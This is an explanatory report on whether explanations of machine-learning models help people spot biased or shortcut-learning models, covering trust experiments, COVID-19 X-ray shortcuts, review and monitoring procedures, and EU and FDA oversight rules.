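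### Accurate details that raise trust in a bad model

In *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models*, Correll, Havens and Nourani (2026) found that more information could increase trust in an unfair model. Their model predicted that every Black man would fail the American bar exam for lawyers and that everyone else would pass. It used no other information about the candidates, such as their grades. Its accuracy was 93.7%, lower than the 94.8% achieved by predicting that everybody would pass.

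The researchers randomly divided 83 people into three groups. All of them saw eight candidates, the model's prediction for each, and a note about where the model came from. The second group also saw accuracy statistics. The third saw those statistics, short profiles of similar candidates, and charts comparing each candidate's scores with everyone else's. All of this was correct, but none of it showed what the model used to make its predictions.

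Participants decided whether each candidate would pass, then rated their trust. Agreement with the model, the measure of reliance, was 82.6% in the third group and averaged 69.5% across the other two. The third group's average trust score was 25.3, compared with 16.8 for the group with the least information. The middle group's average of 20.1 did not differ significantly from either.

The extra agreement did not help. When participants in the third group answered wrongly, they had followed the model 89.3% of the time, compared with 75.3% in the other groups. But some of the agreement may not have come from trust in the model. The profiles gave the real exam results of similar candidates, most of whom had probably passed, so a participant could reasonably have taken them as a reason to answer "pass". The model also answered "pass" for everyone except Black men.

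In the group with the least information, 12 of 28 people mentioned a problem with race or gender in their written answers, and fewer did so in the other groups. Only three of the 83 participants gave a partly correct account of what the model used, and nobody gave a fully correct one. The fairness ratings are weaker evidence. The least informed group rated the model less fair towards different races, but the groups' ratings of gender bias, overall bias and ethics did not differ significantly.

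Developers can also design explanations deliberately to mislead people about a model.

### Whether the two results conflict

A clearer explanation lowered trust in the unfair loan model, while more explanation raised trust in the unfair exam model. The two studies differed mainly in what participants could see. In the loan study, Zhanna Kaufman and colleagues showed sex as one of the features behind each decision. In the exam study, Correll and colleagues deliberately left out the importance of each feature. They also showed the similar candidates' real results instead of the model's predictions for them, which helped hide that the model failed every Black man.

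The results are therefore compatible. People who understood the loan display better had learned something damaging about the model, while those who saw more of the exam display got no direct evidence against it. The extra material may have made the model look more thorough.

In the experiment with the more complicated loan display, people perceived less bias when extra graphs were available, even though the display still showed sex. This suggests that adding detail can raise trust even when the decisive feature is visible, so the amount of detail might also explain part of the exam result. A direct test would add the importance of race and gender to the fullest exam display. If trust then fell below that of the least informed group, leaving out those features was probably the main cause of the original result, but if trust stayed high, the amount of detail would be the better explanation.

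The two studies also differ in their tasks, trust scales and number of participants. Correll and colleagues had fewer than 30 people in each group, so the exact size of the rise is uncertain.

### Clinicians and an irrelevant heat map

Showing people the decisive feature does not help much if they fail to act on it. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes how Sarah Jabbour's team tested this on 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants. The clinicians read about patients with acute respiratory failure, looked at their chest X-rays, and judged whether each had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease.

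Each clinician judged two cases without a model, three with a reasonably accurate model and three with a deliberately biased one. One biased model gave a high probability of pneumonia to anyone aged 80 or over. About half the clinicians also saw heat maps, which for the age-biased model highlighted signs of age such as low bone density, well away from the lungs.

Clinicians working alone were right 73% of the time. The table shows how many percentage points the models added or took away.

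| Model | Without heat maps | With heat maps |
|---|---|---|
| Reasonably accurate | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased | −11.3 | −9.1 |

This experiment measured the effects of relying on a model rather than how much people said they trusted it. The harm from the biased models was much larger than the benefit from the accurate one. Heat maps recovered only about two points of the loss, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The 95% confidence interval runs from a further loss of 2.7 points to a recovery of 7.2, which rules out a full recovery but leaves room for a useful partial one.

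The Hospitalist, a publication for hospital doctors, reports that the fall in accuracy came mainly from lower specificity, meaning clinicians diagnosed more conditions that patients did not have. Jabbour told the publication that the team had meant the heat maps to be obviously faulty and expected clinicians to stop relying on those predictions.

The results may differ from those of the loan study partly because the heat maps required more interpretation. People who see "sex" beside a loan decision can recognize the problem directly, but a doctor cannot tell from a highlighted collarbone that the model has estimated the patient's age. The tasks also differed, since people in the loan study had to say whether the model was biased, while the clinicians had to diagnose a patient. A busy clinician may think a heat map looks strange and still let the prediction affect the diagnosis.

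### Warning people and letting them correct the model

Developers could also tell people directly what a model does badly. In *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026) tried this with 418 people in Britain and a model that looks for melanoma in pictures of skin. One group first learned that slightly rotating, blurring or brightening a picture could greatly change the prediction. Three groups saw examples without this warning, and another saw no examples. Everyone then rated 15 predictions, each shown with a heat map and a reliability score.

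The study measured people's stated trust and compared it with how well the model had done on the cases they saw. The warning had no clear effect on answers to a general trust questionnaire. On individual cases, however, the warned group, which knew the most about the model's weaknesses, gave average trust ratings of about 73 out of 100, compared with 67 for the group without examples. Perhaps they trusted the predictions more because an open account of the model's limits sounds honest.

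The warning itself may not have raised the ratings. Another group saw one confident and one unconfident example, as the warned group did, but no warning. Its average rating, about 71, was not significantly different from the warned group's. This suggests that some kind of preparation raised the ratings slightly.

Ventura and colleagues also report that the set of cases mattered more than the preparation. The set explained about 31% of the variation in how far people's ratings of individual cases were from the model's performance, while the preparation explained about 3%. Part of that difference is built into the calculation, because the model's performance varied between the sets. For the raw ratings, the set explained 6.4% of the variation and the preparation 5.4%.

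The researchers found no evidence that people's trust became more accurate over the 15 cases. But participants never found out the correct diagnoses, so they had little to learn from. The researchers also could not fit a reliable statistical model of how accuracy changed over time.

Correcting a model can lower people's trust in it. In *Soliciting Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback for Interactive Machine Learning Reduces User Trust*, Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan (2020) showed 153 people 90 pictures in which a program had supposedly drawn boxes around all the human faces. The researchers had drawn the boxes by hand, with mistakes in 18 pictures. Everyone judged whether the boxes in each picture were right. One group also had to fix the boxes, and the researchers told them that the program would learn from their corrections.

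The people who made corrections reported less trust and thought the program less accurate, although both groups saw equally good results. This was true whether accuracy rose from 70% to 90% over the three rounds, stayed at 80% or fell from 90% to 70%. The effect was modest, accounting for about 5% of the variation in trust. Honeycutt and colleagues suggest that people remember a mistake more easily when they fix it. *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust, but Task Subjectivity Matters* (Ragan, 2026), a later set of three experiments, reports the same loss of trust for tasks with an objectively correct answer.

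Neither experiment measured reliance, and participants in the first corrected the model's answers rather than its explanations. Still, someone who removes words that a text classifier shouldn't rely on may trust the repaired version too little. A colleague who took no part in the repair could give a useful second opinion.

### When a rise or fall in trust is a good sign

A rise or fall in trust is a good sign if it widens the gap between how readily people accept sound models and how readily they accept faulty ones. Of the experiments above, only Adebayo and colleagues' 2022 study and the one with clinicians compared sound and faulty models both with and without explanations.

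An inspector with one model of unknown quality cannot make that comparison, but can ask whether the explanation would look different if the model were faulty. The accuracy figures and score charts in the exam study would have looked much the same for a fair model, so they were no reason to trust the study's model. In the loan study, a fair model would have shown a smaller contribution from sex, so that contribution was a good reason for distrust.

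Bayes' rule shows how far trust should move:

*odds that the model is sound, after seeing the explanation = odds before × P(explanation | sound) / P(explanation | faulty)*

Each P is the probability of seeing that kind of explanation from a sound or a faulty model. Suppose explanations look clean for 90% of sound models and 60% of faulty ones, and suspicious for the rest. If the inspector starts out thinking the model is equally likely to be sound or faulty, a clean explanation multiplies the odds that it is sound by 0.9/0.6 = 1.5, which raises the probability from 50% to 60%. A suspicious explanation multiplies the odds by 0.1/0.4 = 0.25, which lowers the probability from 50% to 20%.

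With these numbers, a suspicious explanation justifies a much larger change in trust than a clean one. The more often faulty models produce clean explanations, the less reassuring a clean one should be. An inspector who feels sure of a model after seeing a few clean heat maps is probably overconfident.

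## Using the inspection in a decision to deploy

A clean explanation is only weak evidence that a model is sound, so an organisation needs other evidence before deploying the model. The order in which it collects this evidence matters, because people who have already seen an explanation can easily think of a reason why its features make sense.

### The order of a review

Suppose a hospital wants to buy a model that looks for pneumonia in chest X-rays. A review could go as follows:

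1. Write down the question the model has to answer, for which patients and at what moment. List the information it may use, such as the appearance of the lungs, and the artefacts it might have learned, such as hospital tags, the type of scanner and the patient's position.
2. Choose the cases to inspect. Include random cases, some of the model's mistakes, and cases from every hospital and scanner in the data.
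3. Have inspectors look at each X-ray before they see the prediction and explanation, and note anything in the explanation that is not on the permitted list.
4. Test each suspicion by changing only the suspected feature.
5. Measure the model on outside data, with a pass mark set in advance.
6. Record the decision, the reasons for it, and any suspicion that nobody could settle.
7. After release, keep comparing predictions with confirmed diagnoses, and decide beforehand what result would lead the hospital to switch the model off.

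Writing down the question can expose a fault that no list of features would. *Why do probabilistic clinical models fail to transport between sites* makes this point about the model that ranked asthmatic pneumonia patients as low-risk. The model's developers openly assumed that patients at low risk in hospital would also be at low risk at home. A reviewer who had written down that the question was about treatment at home could have asked which patients that assumption was wrong for.

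The list of permitted features should also include how reviewers expect each feature to affect the prediction. Any reviewer would have permitted age in the census model from Kaur and colleagues' experiment, so the list alone would not have exposed the false values at age 38. A note that income should rise gradually with age would have made the jump at that age harder to explain away.

Suspected artefacts are easier to list when the supplier describes how it collected and processed the data. Sometimes a written warning about an artefact already exists, as it did for the diagnosis codes that Ramadan and colleagues studied.

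### How many leaks get through

Suppose 1,000 models come up for review, and 20% of them leak. One team of inspectors rejects 80% of the leaking models and 30% of the clean ones. Another team rejects 40% of each group.

| | Team that can tell them apart | Team that cannot |
|---|---|---|
| Leaking models accepted | 40 of 200 | 120 of 200 |
| Clean models accepted | 560 of 800 | 480 of 800 |
| All models rejected | 400 | 400 |
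| Share of accepted models that leak | 40/600 = 6.7% | 120/600 = 20% |

The second team's approval is no evidence that a model is free of leaks, because the models it approves are as likely to leak as models nobody has inspected. Both teams reject 400 models, so a manager who judged them by their rejection rates would think them equally careful.

The general formula is

*share of accepted models that leak = p(1 − d) / [p(1 − d) + (1 − p)(1 − r)]*

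- *p* is the share of all models that leak.
- *d* is the share of leaking models that the inspectors reject.
- *r* is the share of clean models that they reject.

The result depends heavily on *p*. If half of the models leaked, the better team would accept 100 leaking models and 350 clean ones, so 22% of the models it approved would leak. With the same inspectors, an organisation that buys models trained on hastily combined public datasets should therefore expect a larger share of its approved models to leak than one that controls its own data.

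Even the better team rejects many clean models. Of the 400 models it rejects, 240 are clean, so a rejection at this stage is a good reason to run more tests rather than discard the model.

Outside data can catch some of the leaks the inspectors miss. Suppose a test on outside data rejects 75% of the 40 leaking models that the better team accepted, and 10% of the 560 clean ones. That leaves 10 leaking models among 514, or 1.9%. But this assumes the test works well on the leaks that got past the inspectors. If it catches only 25% of them, perhaps because the outside hospital has the same artefact, 30 of the remaining 534 models leak, or 5.6%.

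### Measuring the inspectors

An organisation seldom knows *d* and *r* for its own inspectors, because nobody knows which of the real models leak. It can estimate both by including models whose faults it knows among those being inspected, as experimenters do with planted artefacts. Airports similarly test baggage screeners by inserting pictures of weapons into X-ray images of real bags.

Someone outside the inspection team would train the test models, half on data with a planted artefact and half on data without one. This person would use the spurious score to check that the faulty models rely on the artefact. The inspection team would then review the test models, unmarked, alongside the real ones, and the person who trained them would make sure that none reached a user.

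The sound test models are as important as the faulty ones, because inspectors who know that some models are deliberately faulty may become suspicious of every model, which would raise both *d* and *r*. To find out whether the explanations help, the organisation could withhold them for a random half of the test models and give inspectors only the predictions.

A small number of test models gives only a rough estimate of *d*. If inspectors reject 16 of 20 faulty models, the estimate is 80%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 58% to 92%. With *p* at 20% and *r* at 30%, the share of accepted models that leak could be from about 3% to 13%. Pooling results over several years would narrow the range if the inspectors and the models stayed much the same.

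The choice of planted artefacts could easily make the inspectors look better than they are. A tag in a corner is easier to see than a slight difference in contrast between two scanners, and real leaks may be subtler than anything the testers thought of. The test set should include cues that cover the whole image, cues that occur in few cases, and table columns that look reasonable but contain information recorded after the time of prediction. Even then, the measured *d* applies only to leaks like the planted ones.

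The same idea applies to programs that search for artefacts. In *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts*, Zhang, Griner and colleagues (2023) propose that a program for detecting shortcuts in chest X-rays should first meet a set of qualification criteria. The shortcuts they studied were image contrast and sharpness.

### Explanations and outside data on COVID-19

Early in the pandemic, several teams reported networks that could detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays with high accuracy. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, trained networks in the same way to find out what such networks learn. Their first dataset combined 112,120 X-rays from one US hospital, none showing COVID-19, with 408 X-rays of infected patients from journal articles and websites, so every difference between the two sources matched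 the label perfectly.

In a second dataset, the 96,270 negative X-rays came from a single hospital, while the 1,596 positive ones came from several hospitals and a different period. This dataset had looked safer because all the X-rays came from the region of Valencia in Spain.

The networks did almost perfectly on held-out images from the dataset they were trained on, but much worse on images from the other one. DeGrave and colleagues report that the AUC fell from 0.992 to 0.76 for networks trained on one dataset, and from 0.995 to 0.70 for those trained on the other. The networks lost about half of their advantage over random guessing in the first case and 60% in the second.

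A drop like this can have causes other than leaked labels. Journals may prefer to print X-rays with obvious signs of disease, whereas the Spanish labels came from laboratory tests, and some patients who tested positive may have had normal-looking lungs. The team therefore relabelled the Spanish images, counting only those in which a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19 as positive. The drop remained, and it also remained when they used simpler models.

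Heat maps then suggested what the networks were using. They sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they also highlighted the edges of the image, arrows from the journal figures, and the letters that technicians place on an X-ray to mark the patient's left or right side. The researchers also trained a program to make negative X-rays resemble positive ones, and the reverse. The program changed the lungs, as a radiologist would expect, but often changed the letters and borders too.

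The team swapped the letters between a positive and a negative image to confirm that they affected the prediction. The predicted probability of COVID-19 for the negative image rose from about one in a million to almost 50%. Only four of 1,000 swaps of random patches of the same size raised it more. The positive image's probability fell only from nearly 100% to 98.8%, so other features of that image, medical or not, were enough for the network to predict COVID-19.

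The outside score might still have been too high. Infected patients' shoulders tended to appear higher in the image in both datasets, and moving the shoulders up in a negative image raised the predicted probability of infection. A network could therefore use the patient's position to do better than guessing in either dataset. Networks trained to recognise a patient's sex, or the direction in which the X-rays passed through the body, also worked well on the other dataset, so sex and X-ray direction could serve as shortcuts too.

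DeGrave and colleagues conclude that only a minority of the networks' performance came from signs of the disease. That seems likely, but they did not measure how much of the outside score came from shortcuts that the two datasets shared. They also call explainable AI a prerequisite for using such models in clinics. The outside scores alone were reason enough to reject these networks, but the explanations also identified cues that better data collection could remove and gave a reason to doubt even the outside scores of 0.70 and 0.76.

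Other COVID-19 studies produced similar results. In *The pitfalls of using open data to develop deep learning solutions* (2021), three published models had AUCs above 0.93 on the public dataset but did far worse on outside images. A clinical review of 500 heat maps found that the maps commonly highlighted bones and soft tissue instead of the cloudy areas in the lungs that are typical of the disease. Imaging Technology News reported evidence that several hospitals had installed one of the three models, COVID-Net, possibly only for research.

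A model with a lower held-out score can be the better choice if its score drops less on outside data. *A Generalizable Artificial Intelligence Model for COVID-19 Classification Task* (2022) describes a model with an AUC of 0.82 on later patients from its own hospital system and between 0.79 and 0.82 on three outside datasets. At the chosen threshold it detected only about half of the infected patients, so it could not replace a laboratory test. But a buyer who compared only held-out scores would have rejected it for a model that scored 0.99 on held-out data and 0.70 on outside data.

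### Monitoring after release

A model can pass every test and start to fail a year later, when the hospital buys a new scanner or changes how it records diagnoses. For this reason, *Why do probabilistic clinical models fail to transport between sites* counts a later period at the same hospital as a new site. Checking for such changes requires confirmed diagnoses, which can take weeks to arrive, so it would be useful if heat maps could warn staff about wrong predictions immediately.

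Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, tested this idea. They trained two networks on X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), then ran them on X-rays from the NIH, Stanford Hospital in California and two hospitals in Hanoi. For each heat map, they divided the share of the highlighting that fell within the chest by the share of the image the chest occupied. A ratio of 1 means the highlighting is no denser in the chest than in the rest of the image.

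The ratio was a poor guide to whether a prediction was right. The team combined it with measures of the model's confidence, mainly how far the model's score was from the cut-off for reporting a disease. Adding the ratio to a detector tuned at the NIH raised the detector's AUC for detecting wrong predictions by at most 0.011, even at the upper end of the confidence intervals.

With one network, the ratio made the detector worse in Hanoi. At the NIH, predictions with more highlighting in the chest had been slightly more likely to be wrong, once the detector took confidence into account, but in Hanoi they were more likely to be right. Much of this reversal probably occurred because the network predicted a different mix of diseases at each place.

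In Hanoi, 56.6% of that network's reports of disease were false alarms. Keeping only the half with the highest confidence reduced this to 42.1%, while keeping the half with the highest ratio reduced it to 50.3%. Confidence is therefore the better basis for monitoring, but it still leaves many false alarms.

A more basic check, testing the network on a modest sample of a hospital's own labelled X-rays, would have found the worst fault. At Stanford, the same network still ranked patients with fluid in the lungs fairly well, with an AUC of 0.83. But at the cut-off chosen for the NIH, it detected 0.8% of those patients, compared with 42.4% at the NIH. A hospital that found this could choose a new cut-off before relying on the model.

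These results concern errors in single cases and do not show that heat maps are useless for finding a leak before release. The ratio measures only whether the highlighting is in the chest, so it would not detect a false cue inside the chest or distinguish a tag from a shoulder. The study also had no human readers.

Monitoring also becomes harder once people act on the predictions. If a model correctly warns that patients are likely to die and doctors save them, its warnings will look like false alarms in the records. The hospital needs to record what staff did after each warning, or it may switch off a model that is helping doctors save patients.

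### What should carry the decision

Researchers disagree about how much explanations should count when deciding whether to approve a model. Ribeiro and colleagues argue that people should use explanations to decide whether to trust a model, and their experiment with two newsgroup classifiers supports this.

The main evidence against this view is that people often miss the fault or keep relying on the model. Much of that evidence comes from people who judged one case at a time and couldn't change the input to see what happened. A reviewer with more time and the means to test a suspicion should do better, but this isn't guaranteed, since the data scientists who accepted the jump at age 38 could also explore the data and the model.

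In *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence*, Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) would rely on rigorous internal and external validation rather than explanations, and they warn against requiring medical models to be explainable. They object mainly to explanations of individual predictions. Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2025) say in *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare* that Ghassemi and colleagues accept that explanations can be useful for studying a model's general behaviour. That position would allow a search for leaks before release, even if doctors never see a heat map.

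Cinà and colleagues reply that validation and explanation can be used together. Clinical trials are slow and expensive, and their patients often differ from those in ordinary practice, so explanations are useful for discarding implausible models before a trial begins. They also think the objection to individual explanations applies mostly to images. A highlighted patch may or may not mean that the model has recognised a kidney, but a doctor who sees that a prediction depends on blood sugar and weight knows what those features are.

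Their first reply is persuasive, and the COVID-19 networks support it by showing that outside data can share an artefact with the training data. Their second reply is weaker. Clear feature names help, but most participants missed the leak in the census data even though its names were clear. A doctor may recognise "blood sugar" without knowing that staff measured it only after they suspected diabetes.

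In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019), Cynthia Rudin argues that high-stakes models should be interpretable from the start. A separate explanation of a complicated model must be wrong in places, because one that matched the model everywhere would amount to the model itself. Rudin also disputes that simpler models are generally less accurate, particularly for tables with meaningful columns. Cinà and colleagues point to a stroke model that was as easy to read as an ordinary clinical score and as accurate as the best machine-learning methods.

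An interpretable model removes doubt about whether the explanation is faithful, but the reader still has to recognise and understand the leak. *Why do probabilistic clinical models fail to transport between sites* credits Caruana and colleagues' readable pneumonia model with exposing the asthma problem, but criticises patching it by changing the weight for asthma. The patched model still predicted survival with hospital care, so it could be wrong, for reasons nobody had noticed, about sending other patients home.

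Some people would accept a less accurate model if they could understand how it works. In an article quoted by HealthExec, Babic and colleagues allow this where fair procedure matters most, although they consider the general enthusiasm for explainability in healthcare overstated. The choice is harder for X-rays than for tabular data, because a doctor would learn little from a readable formula based on individual pixels. A reasonable policy is to try an interpretable model first and ask the developers to show on outside data what a more complicated one would add.

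Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, more broadly criticize explanations that a separate method produces after training. They describe a paradox in which a faithful account of a large network is too complicated for its users, but an account simple enough to understand leaves out or distorts what the network does. They propose that experts verify a model's outputs and certify the model, much as doctors prescribed paracetamol for decades based on clinical tests without fully knowing how it works.

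The paradox matters less for finding leaks than for explaining a whole model. A six-word list left out nearly everything about the newsgroup classifier, but one of those words, "Posting", was enough to show that something was wrong. Afroogh and colleagues limit their argument to explanations meant to give users the right amount of trust, and accept that the same tools help developers find faults.

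Some of their evidence is also weaker than it looks. They cite an experiment in which clinicians became less accurate when they saw a biased model's predictions with explanations. But accuracy fell slightly more when clinicians saw the predictions without explanations, so the experiment suggests that the explanations gave little protection, not that they caused the harm.

The comparison with paracetamol supports testing, but the drug works in much the same way from one hospital to the next, whereas a model's performance may depend on a hospital's scanners, patients and record-keeping. Certification would therefore have to cover the hospital where the model is used and expire when conditions there change.

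Approval should depend mainly on how the model performs on outside data. If a model passes its tests but an explanation looks suspicious, that is reason enough to delay approval until someone has checked the suspicion. A model that fails its tests should not be approved, even if its explanations look sensible.

### What the law and medical guidance require

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, sets rules for human oversight of "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring, education and policing. Under Article 14, the people who oversee such a system must be able, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, to:

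- understand what it can and cannot do, and monitor it for faults and unexpected results;
- remain aware that people tend to rely on a machine's output automatically or too much, which the Act calls automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly, taking into account the available methods of interpretation;
- decide not to use the system, or override its output;
- interrupt it safely, with a stop button or something similar.

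These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them that summer. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, the rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, including those just mentioned, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by the EU safety laws listed in Annex I. The preamble to *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which made the change, gives delays in preparing technical standards and setting up national systems for assessment as the reason.

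Diagnostic software generally belongs in the later group if it counts as a medical device and needs an outside assessment. The exact rules it must meet could still change, because the new regulation lets the European Commission limit some of the Act's requirements where a product law already gives equivalent protection.

Article 14 requires neither an explanation for every prediction nor a test of whether overseers can spot a faulty model. Being aware of over-reliance is a much lower standard than avoiding it. In Adebayo and colleagues' 2022 experiment, a warning about artefacts made some people more critical of both sound and faulty models. Testing overseers on models with planted artefacts would give a company better evidence that its oversight works than a record that staff had attended a course.

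The 2026 regulation also relaxed a related duty on staff training. Companies previously had to ensure, as best they could, that staff who worked with AI knew enough about it. They now have to take steps to help staff develop that knowledge, but don't have to guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level.

Guidance from medical regulators comes closer to addressing leaks. In 2021, the US Food and Drug Administration, Health Canada and Britain's medicines regulator published ten principles, *Good Machine Learning Practice for Medical Device Development*. Under the principles, developers should keep training and test data independent, and consider whether shared patients, hospitals or data collection methods link the two. They should also test the device in clinically relevant conditions, assess how well the person and the model perform together, and monitor the model after release. The principles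 are not binding, and a developer could follow them without asking an inspector to look for a leak.
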